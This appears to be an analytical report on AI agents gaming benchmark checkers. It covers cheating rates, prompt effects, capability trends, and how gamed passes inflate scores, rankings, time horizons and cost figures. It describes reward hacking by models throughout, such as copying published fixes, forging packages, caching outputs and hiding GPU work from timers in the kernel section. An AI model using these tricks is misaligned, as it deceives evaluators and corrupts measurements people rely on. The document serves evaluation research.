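| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 games the checker at a rate of 0%, 4.1% or 11%, depending on the test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would look fairly honest if only the software tasks counted. Both tests give Claude Opus 5.5 a far lower rate than the other two models, but they rank those two in opposite orders. The rate therefore depends on both the model and the test, and large differences between models on the same test are more reliable than the rates themselves.

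The Gray Swan figures need particular caution because neither iAfrica nor Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, which gives the same numbers, describes the scenarios or explains how Gray Swan decides that a model has gamed one. The 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra also can't be compared directly with the 47% that CheatBench gives its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model may well be better behaved, but the gap could also come from differences between the tests, since GPT-6 Astra's own rate fell to 2.8% when Phan and colleagues added one short sentence to its instructions.

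### What instructions change

Phan and colleagues tried the sentence "Don't cheat!" and also a reminder to solve the problem independently. The table gives the average over all ten categories.

| Prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| With the reminder to work independently | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
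| With "Don't cheat!" | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

Phan and colleagues left these rules out of the original prompts because users rarely list every dishonest way to do a job. They argue that tests with explicit prohibitions may underestimate cheating in ordinary use. The large drop for GPT-6 Astra supports this argument, but it also suggests that much of the model's behaviour came from failing to infer an unstated rule or giving it little weight. A user who only wanted the result might have welcomed some of these shortcuts.

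Another possible explanation is that the reminder makes the agent suspect that its honesty is being tested, and it behaves well only because it expects scrutiny. The evidence for this is weak, since agents that voiced this suspicion cheated more often than the rest (74.6% of runs compared with 62.3%). But an agent that has found a planted answer has more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat, so the comparison doesn't rule this explanation out.

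Small changes to the goal can matter as much as prohibitions. In a chess task from another evaluation, agents played against a strong chess program and could secretly get moves from a chess engine. The original prompt described a test of whether the agent could beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do unaided. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to describe a test of chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%.

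Zhong and colleagues found that prompt wording had an even larger effect on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 gamed 92% of the tasks when instructed to implement the function, pass all the tests and leave them unmodified, but 1% when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. This stricter prompt lowered o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. Strict wording helped much less on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 gamed 54% with the strict prompt and 66% with a looser one.

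Zhong and colleagues got better results by letting agents end the task with a fixed phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's gaming rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The earlier instruction had also told agents to stop, but the harness kept asking for another attempt after each failure. Averaged over all the models, repeated attempts with feedback raised the gaming rate from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on the ordinary tasks rose only from 80% to 83%.

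Warnings do not always help, as BAITBENCH and one of METR's tasks for o3 showed. Wording seems to help most when the agent has misread what the user wants or has no acceptable way to stop, and least when training has made the shortcut habitual. For example, in Hu and colleagues' runs, even a prohibition during training only slowed the gaming.

### Whether stronger models game more

The evidence on whether more capable models game checkers more often appears contradictory. Zhong and colleagues report that more capable models generally had higher gaming rates on ImpossibleBench, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of any public model it had tested. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer agents. But the UK's AI Security Institute found no relation between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests, according to CyberScoop.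 Some newer models also game less than their predecessors, as the Claude models released after Claude Sonnet 3.7 did on ImpossibleBench.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each test counts. ImpossibleBench counts only exploits that succeed, so a weak model that tries to game the tests and fails scores as well as one that never tries. That alone would make stronger models look worse. The AI Security Institute counts attempts, and its rate for the older GPT-5.4 (14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*) was slightly higher than its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). *Every Model Cheats* (2026) draws the same distinction for another set of cybersecurity tasks. It counts failed attempts and probing as well as successful exploits, whereas an earlier audit had found that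 3.4% of successful runs depended on published solutions or overwritten tests.

When a task has an honest solution, a stronger model is more likely to find it, so it has less need of a shortcut. When there is no honest solution, greater skill can only help the model cheat. The tests mostly fit this pattern. Cheating rises most clearly with model strength in ImpossibleBench, where no honest pass exists. In Thaman's benchmark, where honest solutions do exist, the correlation between a model's success rate and its exploit rate is only about 0.26 across the 13 models. This correlation is hard to interpret because a copied answer can count as a success.

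How often an agent cheats also depends on how often it finds a shortcut. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of CheatBench's planted clues than the newer agents did, but this explains only part of the difference in cheating, since they also acted less often on the clues they found. The trend differs between the two companies. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheating rate rose from 52.6% to 100% on writing tasks, from 0% to 100% on protein tasks and from 5% to 40% on tasks based on office work. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 95% to 35% on writing tasks but rose from 5% to 70% on protein tasks and from 30% to 55% on office tasks.

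Training probably accounts for the largest differences. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have similar success rates in Thaman's benchmark, 77.8% and 81.2%, but their exploit rates differ by a factor of more than 20. Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8% over CheatBench's nine agent categories, while its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged about 11% with the same harness. If greater capability makes models game checkers more, it can't explain that fall. CyberScoop reports that the AI Security Institute's researchers likewise attribute differences in cheating to training and alignment methods.

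More capable models thus have more ways to game a checker but, on solvable tasks, less reason to do so. Whether a model games checkers depends more on its training than on its capability, and developers can change that training between versions. If two models try to cheat equally often, the stronger one is still more dangerous because more of its attempts will work. Claude Opus 5.5's low average gaming rate and its 62% rate in mathematics suggest that training can remove gaming from most kinds of work while leaving it common in another.

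## How gaming inflates reported success

A model that gamed 30% of its passes might have solved many of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available, so its score isn't necessarily 30% too high. Measuring the inflation requires three pass rates. The raw pass rate is the share of tasks on which the checker accepts a submission. The earned pass rate counts every detected gamed pass as a failure. The sealed pass rate comes from rerunning the tasks after closing the known routes for gaming.

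Let R be the raw rate, g the share of passes that are gamed, and k the share of those gamed tasks that the model still solves once the routes are closed. If nothing else changes between the two sets of runs, then

earned rate = R(1 − g)

sealed rate = R(1 − g) + Rgk

inflation = raw rate − sealed rate = Rg(1 − k).

Measuring skill by the raw rate means assuming that k is 1, and measuring it by the earned rate means assuming that k is 0. An audit of trajectories can estimate g, but measuring k requires new runs.

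The value of k can be very low. In a task from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, three models passed by downloading a published description of the robot they had to reconstruct. After Luo and colleagues blocked outside network access, only one of nine new attempts passed. On ordinary bug fixes, k seems to be much higher.

### Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8. At its highest reasoning setting, the model passed 87.1% of SWE-bench Pro. An auditing model read the 731 trajectories without seeing which had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix or worked it out. It found that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

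Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a stricter harness. This harness replaced the repository's history with a single commit before the agent started, and blocked network access except to approved software package registries. The pass rate fell to 73.0%.

The table converts these percentages into tasks, assuming one run for each of the 731.

| | Share of tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw passes | 87.1% | 637 |
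| Passes that retrieved the fix | 54.9% | 401 |
| Earned passes | 32.2% | 236 |
| Sealed passes | 73.0% | 534 |

Retrieved fixes account for 54.9 points of Opus 4.8's raw score, but closing the routes lowered its score by only 14.1 points. On balance, the model lost about a quarter of its retrieved passes and kept the rest, so k is about 0.74. It could solve nearly three quarters of these tasks without looking up the answer, though someone who read only the audit might conclude that it could solve a third.

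The earned rate is still useful because it gives the share of tasks for which the original runs contain evidence of independent work. Scoring copied fixes as failures is a cautious convention.

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, found a similar pattern while repairing the benchmark. A frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%. Cursor measured the net change in the whole score, while Scale AI tracked individual tasks, but both results suggest that the model could have solved most of the copied tasks without copying.

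### What else changes between the runs

The difference between raw and sealed rates measures gaming only if closing the routes has no other effect, and it usually does. Cursor's strict harness blocked documentation sites along with GitHub. Looking up how a library function behaves is ordinary programming work, so part of the 14.1-point difference could come from the loss of legitimate help. Jain presents the difference as a proxy for the combined effect of the leaks and does not separate gaming from the loss of legitimate help.

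Agents can also game a sealed run. Dan and colleagues found that some agents without network access forged a software package they could not download. The forgeries passed when the harness graded them in the agent's own container and failed in a clean one. Closing the network also doesn't remove fixes that a model memorised in training. Both problems can inflate the success rate of a sealed run, though the rate can also be too low for a different reason.

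Chance also affects scores, because the same model often passes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. In a separate experiment, Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models with three harnesses on 642 tasks. About 65% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs that the task, model and harness did not explain. These differences largely average out over a whole benchmark, where the standard error was 0.6 to 1.4 points, so a drop of 14.1 points is far too large to be due to chance.

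Counts of tasks that switch from passing to failing are more affected by chance. The model had passed all 351 of Scale AI's tasks, so some of the 114 that it later failed would probably have failed on any second attempt. Dan and colleagues cite another result that helps estimate how many. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, blocked the leaks and reran a model, which failed 186 tasks it had passed before and passed 15 it had failed. Chance alone would have produced about as many changes in each direction, so most of the 186 new failures came from the blocked leaks or something else about the new setup.

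Instructions also change the size of the gap. Jain reports that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a coding model, Composer 2.5, that competes with Claude, and it recommends private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench over public ones. But it reported that Composer 2.5 had the study's largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%, and that it does not consider the higher score reliable. A company that wanted only to discredit its rivals would probably not have published that. Scale AI's separate finding is more reassuring, although Scale AI has a stake in its own benchmark.

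### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would take to complete it. METR calculated this horizon in three ways for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
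| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Scored as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which corresponds to the earned pass rate. Counting it as success corresponds to the raw rate. METR published no sealed version. If GPT-5.6 Sol could have solved some of the tasks honestly, as Opus 4.8 could, the 11.3-hour estimate is too low.

Discarding the cheating runs also introduces bias. If a model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot do, discarding those runs removes its likely failures and keeps its successes. In this case it also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

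METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

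The three estimates differ so widely because of how METR calculates a horizon. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results. When a strong model still passes most of the longest tasks, the curve has not yet dropped to 50%, and the fit has to extend it beyond the data.

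Suppose a model passes 90% of its one-hour tasks and attempts ten 16-hour tasks. With only these two task lengths, the curve goes exactly through both results.

| 16-hour tasks passed | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 10 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 30 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 91 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 1,830 hours |

If the model solved four of the long tasks honestly and gamed four others, counting the gamed passes would double its pass rate on those tasks but multiply its horizon, the task length at which its success curve crosses 50%, by about 180. The gamed passes bring its success on long tasks closer to its success on short ones, which flattens the curve and moves the crossing to longer tasks. The curve also uses the logarithm of task length, so each equal step along that axis multiplies the number of hours by the same factor.

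METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or more. When METR (2026) introduced the suite, it had measured human times for just five of these 31 and estimated the rest. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the figures of 71 and 270 hours describe tasks that the suite does not contain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

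A few results obtained without cheating can also move the horizon. When METR (2026) tested its modelling assumptions by removing the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the change came from a handful of RE-Bench tasks on which the model had done very well, apparently without cheating. METR also tried counting all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This lowered the fitted horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve fell more steeply without the failures on easy tasks.

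GPT-5.6 Sol's standing among its competitors also depends on the scoring rule. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

### Rankings and trends

Cursor's results show that gaming raises some models' scores more than others, which can change their rankings. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends SWE-bench to other programming languages. The table gives seven of them, with their ranks among all 18.

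| Model and setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Gap in points | Rank, standard | Rank, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 | 8 | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 | 11 | 13 |
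| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 | 15 | 8 |

In the strict harness, the best system stays first, but Composer 2.5 drops from ninth to last and Opus 4.6 climbs from fifteenth to eighth. The exact order in the middle deserves little weight, since the systems ranked eighth to fifteenth are within two points of one another. Composer's fall is more convincing because it lost 7.5 points, while some systems ranked near it lost fewer than four.

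The effect on the trend is larger. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, both at the highest setting, the score rose by 14.8 points in the standard harness and 6.0 in the strict one, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared when Cursor closed the leaks. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the improvement shrank from 6.4 points to 1.6. Opus 4.8 also lost more than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, 14.1 points compared with less than one.

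More reasoning also widened the gap between the standard and strict harnesses for Opus 4.8, from 5.2 points at the lowest reasoning setting to 9.1 at the highest. The standard harness therefore overstated the benefit of the extra reasoning, showing a gain of 11.7 points compared with 7.7 in the strict one.

A newer model does not always have a more inflated score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a slightly smaller gap than GPT-5.4 at the same setting.

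A score can also fall because a newer model has stopped gaming. Luo and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1, on SWE-Bench Pro. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks, and Fable 5 had gamed 12 of those 13. Fable 5.1 may be just as capable, but its lower raw score would make it look worse. GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, while the number of tasks with a violation fell from 71 to zero. Astra therefore passed at least 63 of the 71 tasks that Sol had gamed, apparently by permitted means.

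These comparisons only roughly show what the earlier models could have achieved without gaming the checker, because the later models may be more skilled and the settings were not matched. Luo and colleagues caution that the change may not reflect better alignment.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories.

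### Correct solutions that checkers reject

False rejects, in which a checker fails a correct solution, also distort reported scores, but they lower them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined this problem in the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

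In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, read type hints. The held-out tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before the tests begin. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not part of the task. One sympy task describes a single fault in a function for finding modular roots, but the developers' pull request fixed three, and the tests check all of them.

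OpenAI chose tasks that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If every honest solution to those tasks were rejected, an agent that fixed every bug would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the remaining failures were weak evidence of the models' limits.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while software engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

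Some of these faults can raise scores, because the tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' review gave it to 4.1%. By these counts, about a seventh to a quarter of the broken tasks are too easy to pass, and most of the others reject correct work or mislead the agent.

### How the two errors interact

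The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro when OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks were broken, even a model that passed every sound task would have needed to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. Weak tests and lucky guesses could explain some of those passes, and copying the official patches could explain many more. The official patch for the pyreverse task defines `get_annotation`, so an agent that copies the patch passes a test that an equally good solution written from scratch would fail.

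Memorization also inflates reported success. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to pass as written. One, from Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that was not in the task description. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official fix or details of the problem statement for at least some tasks.

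These faults make the sealed rate for Opus 4.8 harder to interpret, because Cursor ran the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Without access to the official patches, the model may have fixed some bugs correctly and still failed because its code did not match an unstated detail. The 14.1-point drop is a drop in passes, and correct repairs may have fallen by less. Scale AI's 114 lost passes may also include correct repairs. After Dan and colleagues repaired the faulty tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them without network access. Opus 5 is a newer model, but its score suggests that faults in the tasks caused many of the failures on the old version.

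False rejects seem to disturb rankings less than gaming does. *Benchmarks as Software* reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, which found faults in 28 of 89 tasks. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their order, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new scores (1 means an identical order). The same calculation gives about 0.76 for Cursor's standard and strict scores. A plausible reason is that a faulty test hinders every agent that attempts the task, whereas only some agents take a shortcut. The comparison is loose because many of Cursor's 18 scores are so close together that small changes reorder them.

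### Why the net error has to be measured

A raw pass rate differs from the true success rate in two ways:

raw rate − true rate = passes that do not reflect permitted, correct work − correct, permitted work that the checker rejects,

with each term as a share of all tasks. Suppose an agent passes 80 tasks out of 100. It gamed 15 of these, and the checker also rejected 10 correct solutions. The agent really completed 75 tasks. The raw score of 80 is 5 points too high, but a score corrected only for gaming would be 65, which is 10 points too low. Removing one error has moved the result further from the truth.

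The number of faulty tasks does not show how large either error is. Dan and colleagues sorted the 480 tasks they repaired or discarded by type of fault. About 400 had faults that make correct solutions fail, and 56 had faults that make a task easier or let incomplete work pass. The old scores were not necessarily too low, because many of the 400 had defects in their grading files that may have changed few results, while a single leak, such as a repair left in the repository's history, can affect hundreds of tasks.

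The balance between leaks and false rejects also differs between models on the same benchmark. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from the leaks, so false rejects probably made its score too low. Composer 2.5 gained about 20 points, so its score was too high unless the checker rejected correct work on a fifth of the tasks. The same correction would be wrong for at least one of the two models.

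To estimate the net error, reviewers must judge samples of both accepted and rejected submissions from the same model by the same standard. Most audits have examined only one of these groups. Luo and colleagues read only trajectories that had passed, which can lower a score but not raise it. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 struggled with, where false rejects are most likely.

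## How gaming distorts measured cost

When an AI agent writes software, gaming can make either of two costs look lower than it is. One is the cost of the agent's run, in time, money or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which its users pay for). The other is the cost of running the program the agent delivers.

### Cost per pass and cost per success

Cost per pass is the spending on all runs divided by the number of submissions the checker accepts. Cost per success is the same spending divided by the number of submissions that really do the task. Both include spending on failed runs but exclude the cost of human review.

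Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It passes 40 honestly at $5 each, games 20 at $1 each with submissions that don't do the task, and fails 40 at $8 each. It spends $540 in total. With 60 passes, the cost per pass is $9.00, but only 40 submissions do the task, so the cost per success is $13.50. If g is the share of passes that do not do the task, and the checker rejects no correct work, then

cost per success = cost per pass / (1 − g).

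Here g is one third. The formula corrects the number of successes, but the $540 still includes 20 unusually cheap runs. Suppose someone closes the shortcuts and reruns those 20 tasks, so the agent has to attempt them properly. If 5 succeed at $5 each and 15 fail at $8 each, the 20 tasks cost $145 instead of $20. The total is then $665 for 45 successes, or about $14.78 per success.

An error of this size can change which agent looks cheaper. Suppose a second agent solves 50 of the tasks without gaming the checker, at $5 each, and fails the other 50 at $8 each. It costs $13.00 per pass, which appears 44% more expensive than the first agent but is really about 12% cheaper.

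A sealed rerun can also lower the cost per success. If 15 of the 20 gamed tasks succeeded in the rerun, the 55 successes would cost $635 in total, or $11.55 each. In Cursor's audit, Claude Opus 4.8 seemed able to solve about three quarters of the SWE-bench Pro tasks whose fixes it had retrieved. If its spending had stayed the same, its cost per pass would be multiplied by 2.7 if every retrieved fix were scored as a failure, but by only 1.2 using its sealed pass rate.

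### Shortcuts taken after a failed attempt

Gamed runs can also be the most expensive ones. Suppose the agent spends $8 on an honest attempt at each of the 20 tasks, fails, and then takes the $1 shortcut. Each gamed run now costs $9. With the shortcuts closed, all 20 runs would fail at a cost of $8 each. The table compares this case with the earlier ones.

| Case | Spending | Passes | Successes | Cost per pass | Cost per success |
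|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick shortcuts | $540 | 60 | 40 | $9.00 | $13.50 |
| Shortcuts closed, 5 of 20 succeed | $665 | 45 | 45 | $14.78 | $14.78 |
| Shortcuts closed, 15 of 20 succeed | $635 | 55 | 55 | $11.55 | $11.55 |
| Shortcuts after a failed attempt | $700 | 60 | 40 | $11.67 | $17.50 |
| Shortcuts closed, none of 20 succeeds | $680 | 40 | 40 | $17.00 | $17.00 |

Even with late shortcuts, the cost per pass ($11.67) is about a third lower than the cost per success without them ($17.00), because each shortcut turns a failure into a pass for an extra $1. Gaming would make this agent look more expensive than it is only if each shortcut cost more than $17 to find. At $20 per shortcut, the cost per pass would be $18.00.

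### What gamed runs cost in practice

There is little evidence on which pattern is more common, because few published studies seem to report tokens or time separately for gamed and honest runs. Individual cases support both. In Thaman's log-search task, o3 copied the answers in two tool calls, while an honest solution took about eight. In SpecBench, Codex wrote its lookup table after it had already written a real compiler in the same run. Zhao and colleagues publish their spending by agent, which averages about $51 per run for Codex and $3 for Claude Code, but they do not separate gamed runs from honest ones.

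A quick shortcut can save more than its length suggests. At each step, the harness usually sends the model the whole history of the run again. If every tool call adds one unit of text, n calls require the model to read

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

units. Eight calls then cost 36 units and two calls cost 3, which is a twelfth as much, not a quarter. Providers often charge less for repeated text, so the real saving is smaller. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 software projects with time limits of 2 to 10 hours, found that text written by the models made up only about 0.5% of all tokens. Most of the rest was resent history.

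SWE-Marathon logged tokens and checked for gaming in all 1,300 runs, so it has the records needed for a proper comparison. Its results for GPT-5.5 suggest that gaming might save tokens. The model used a median of 0.40 million tokens per run in Terminus 2, a general harness, and 4.8 million in Codex. Gaming accounted for 57% of its classified failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex. Shortcuts may explain part of the difference in tokens, but Claude Opus 4.7, which almost never submitted an exploit, also used about a fifth as many tokens in Terminus 2 as in Claude Code, so much of the difference could come from the harness.

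### Published costs per solved task

Gaming can distort cost per pass most when agents spend most of their money on tasks they fail. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 77 tasks with a three-hour limit per task. Every model spent 83% to 99% of its money on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on a solved task and $664 on an unsolved one. Including spending on unsolved tasks, the cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for Astra, which also solved the most tasks.

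Long runs are more expensive than shortcuts. The third hour accounted for 51% of spending but only 21% of the solutions, so a solution found in that hour cost about $708, compared with $90 in the first. Li and colleagues calculated these costs from list prices without discounts for repeated text, which probably exaggerates the difference.

An imaginary model with Astra's average costs that solves 37 of the 77 tasks spends about $819 per solved task. If it gamed the checker on five of the 40 tasks it failed, spending $101 on each, that figure would fall to $654. Passes would rise by 14%, but the cost per pass would drop by 20% because gaming would also remove five expensive failures. Nothing suggests that this happened in the benchmark. Li and colleagues checked passing runs for access to hidden files or the grader and kept only clean attempts.

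At high pass rates, a few gamed passes change measured cost much less. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2, with pass rates between 84% and 98%. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi harness and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, although its pass rates differed by less than two points. For each combination of model and harness, the model typically wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens in a failed run as in a solved one, so replacing a failure with a quick gamed pass would usually save tokens.

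Gaming could distort these cost figures more than the benchmark's main results, because the harness graded these runs in the agent's own container, where a forged software package can pass. But Dan and colleagues reported forgeries in only a handful of tasks in the main runs. One forged pass among about 600 would change the tokens per solved task by a fraction of a percent, so any bias is probably small.

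Failed attempts can take about as long as successful ones. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Zeng, Liu and Lin had agents extend their own code through 5 to 15 stages. When the same model passed a stage in some runs and failed it in others, its passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05. A shortcut on such tasks would therefore save time only if it was quicker than an ordinary attempt, whether that attempt would pass or fail.

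### Comparisons of cost and performance

A cost-performance frontier shows the systems for which no alternative is both cheaper and better. Gamed passes can put a system on the frontier by raising its score, lowering its cost or both. In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues found gamed submissions in 132 runs (10.2%), but the checker rejected all of them. The frontier based on full passes therefore contains no known gamed passes, though the researchers warn that their audit cannot detect exploits that leave no trace. Failed attempts at gaming can make an agent look worse on this frontier, because they cost money and add no passes.

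Desai and colleagues also drew a frontier from partial scores, which mostly measure the share of tests passed. A run that an anti-cheating check catches gets a final score of zero, but it can keep a high partial score, partly by gaming the remaining tests. They present partial scores as a diagnostic aid, not as a measure of success. A frontier drawn from them is a poor basis for choosing the best-value agent.

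Spending more on a task can also raise the test score more than it improves the program. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between visible and held-out scores after each step of the search. The gap persisted with more steps, and in several settings it grew. A graph of visible score against spending would therefore exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget.

### Price indices

Gaming could also exaggerate how quickly AI is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of reaching a given benchmark score, including scores in software engineering. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), that study found that the price falls five- to tenfold each year. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

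Most studies of price trends track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, so a single inflated score can distort the result. Suppose the cheapest model to score 60% cost $10 per task last year. This year, a model that costs $2 per task also scores 60%, but 15 of those points come from gaming the checker. The measured price falls fivefold, although the new model might score only 45% if it couldn't game the checker.

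Zhu uses 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate the price of a constant level of capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this price fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms). The average list price of the benchmarked models rose slightly over the same period, so the whole decline came from their higher measured capability.

Zhu then removed six benchmarks with signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the test material in training. The models' ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated rate of decline fell by 0.40 and 0.51 under two statistical methods. Under the method behind the main estimate, it fell by 0.17, which could be due to chance. Contamination is a different problem from gaming, but a gamed score would affect the index in the same way, by making a newer model look more capable.

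Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task once quality was held constant. This test is weak because it used token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 for every earlier month. Zhu's results show that an index can be sensitive to inflated scores, but they don't show that gaming has biased any of these estimates.

### Programs that appear faster than they are

Benchmarks that ask for fast programs try to measure the second kind of cost, the cost of running what the agent delivers. KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks, each with a reference program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model has to write a GPU kernel that produces the same output more quickly. The harness checks the output, times both programs and calculates

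speed-up = reference running time / measured running time of the new kernel.

If gaming brings the measured time close to zero, the measured speed-up becomes very large, and a few such results can dominate an average. Suppose 67 kernels are no faster than their references and another 33 falsely appear 50 times as fast. The mean measured speed-up is about 17, and the geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight, is still 3.6.

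Code can appear faster than it is by moving work to where the timer does not record it. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and KernelBench timed only the main stream. A kernel that needs 10 milliseconds could run 9.5 of them on another stream, and the timer would record 0.5. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write fast kernels. In the first version of the training, 82 of the model's 250 kernels (32.8%) exploited this flaw, which led to a measured overall speed-up of 18×.

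A submission can also change the timer itself. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that automatic checks led to the rejection of 589 kernels from an optimisation agent, or 14.5% of all submissions. The table gives the four most common methods.

| Method | How the kernel appears faster | Rejected kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | It calculates with less precise numbers, then converts the result to the required format | 259 (6.4%) |
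| Altered timer | It replaces the function that reports elapsed time | 134 (3.3%) |
| Hidden stream | It runs work on a stream that the timer does not record | 100 (2.5%) |
| Cached output | It saves the answer during the correctness check and returns it during timing | 67 (1.6%) |

Lowering precision differs from the other methods because the kernel actually runs faster. Programmers often accept less precise results in exchange for speed, so it is gaming only if the task requires full precision.

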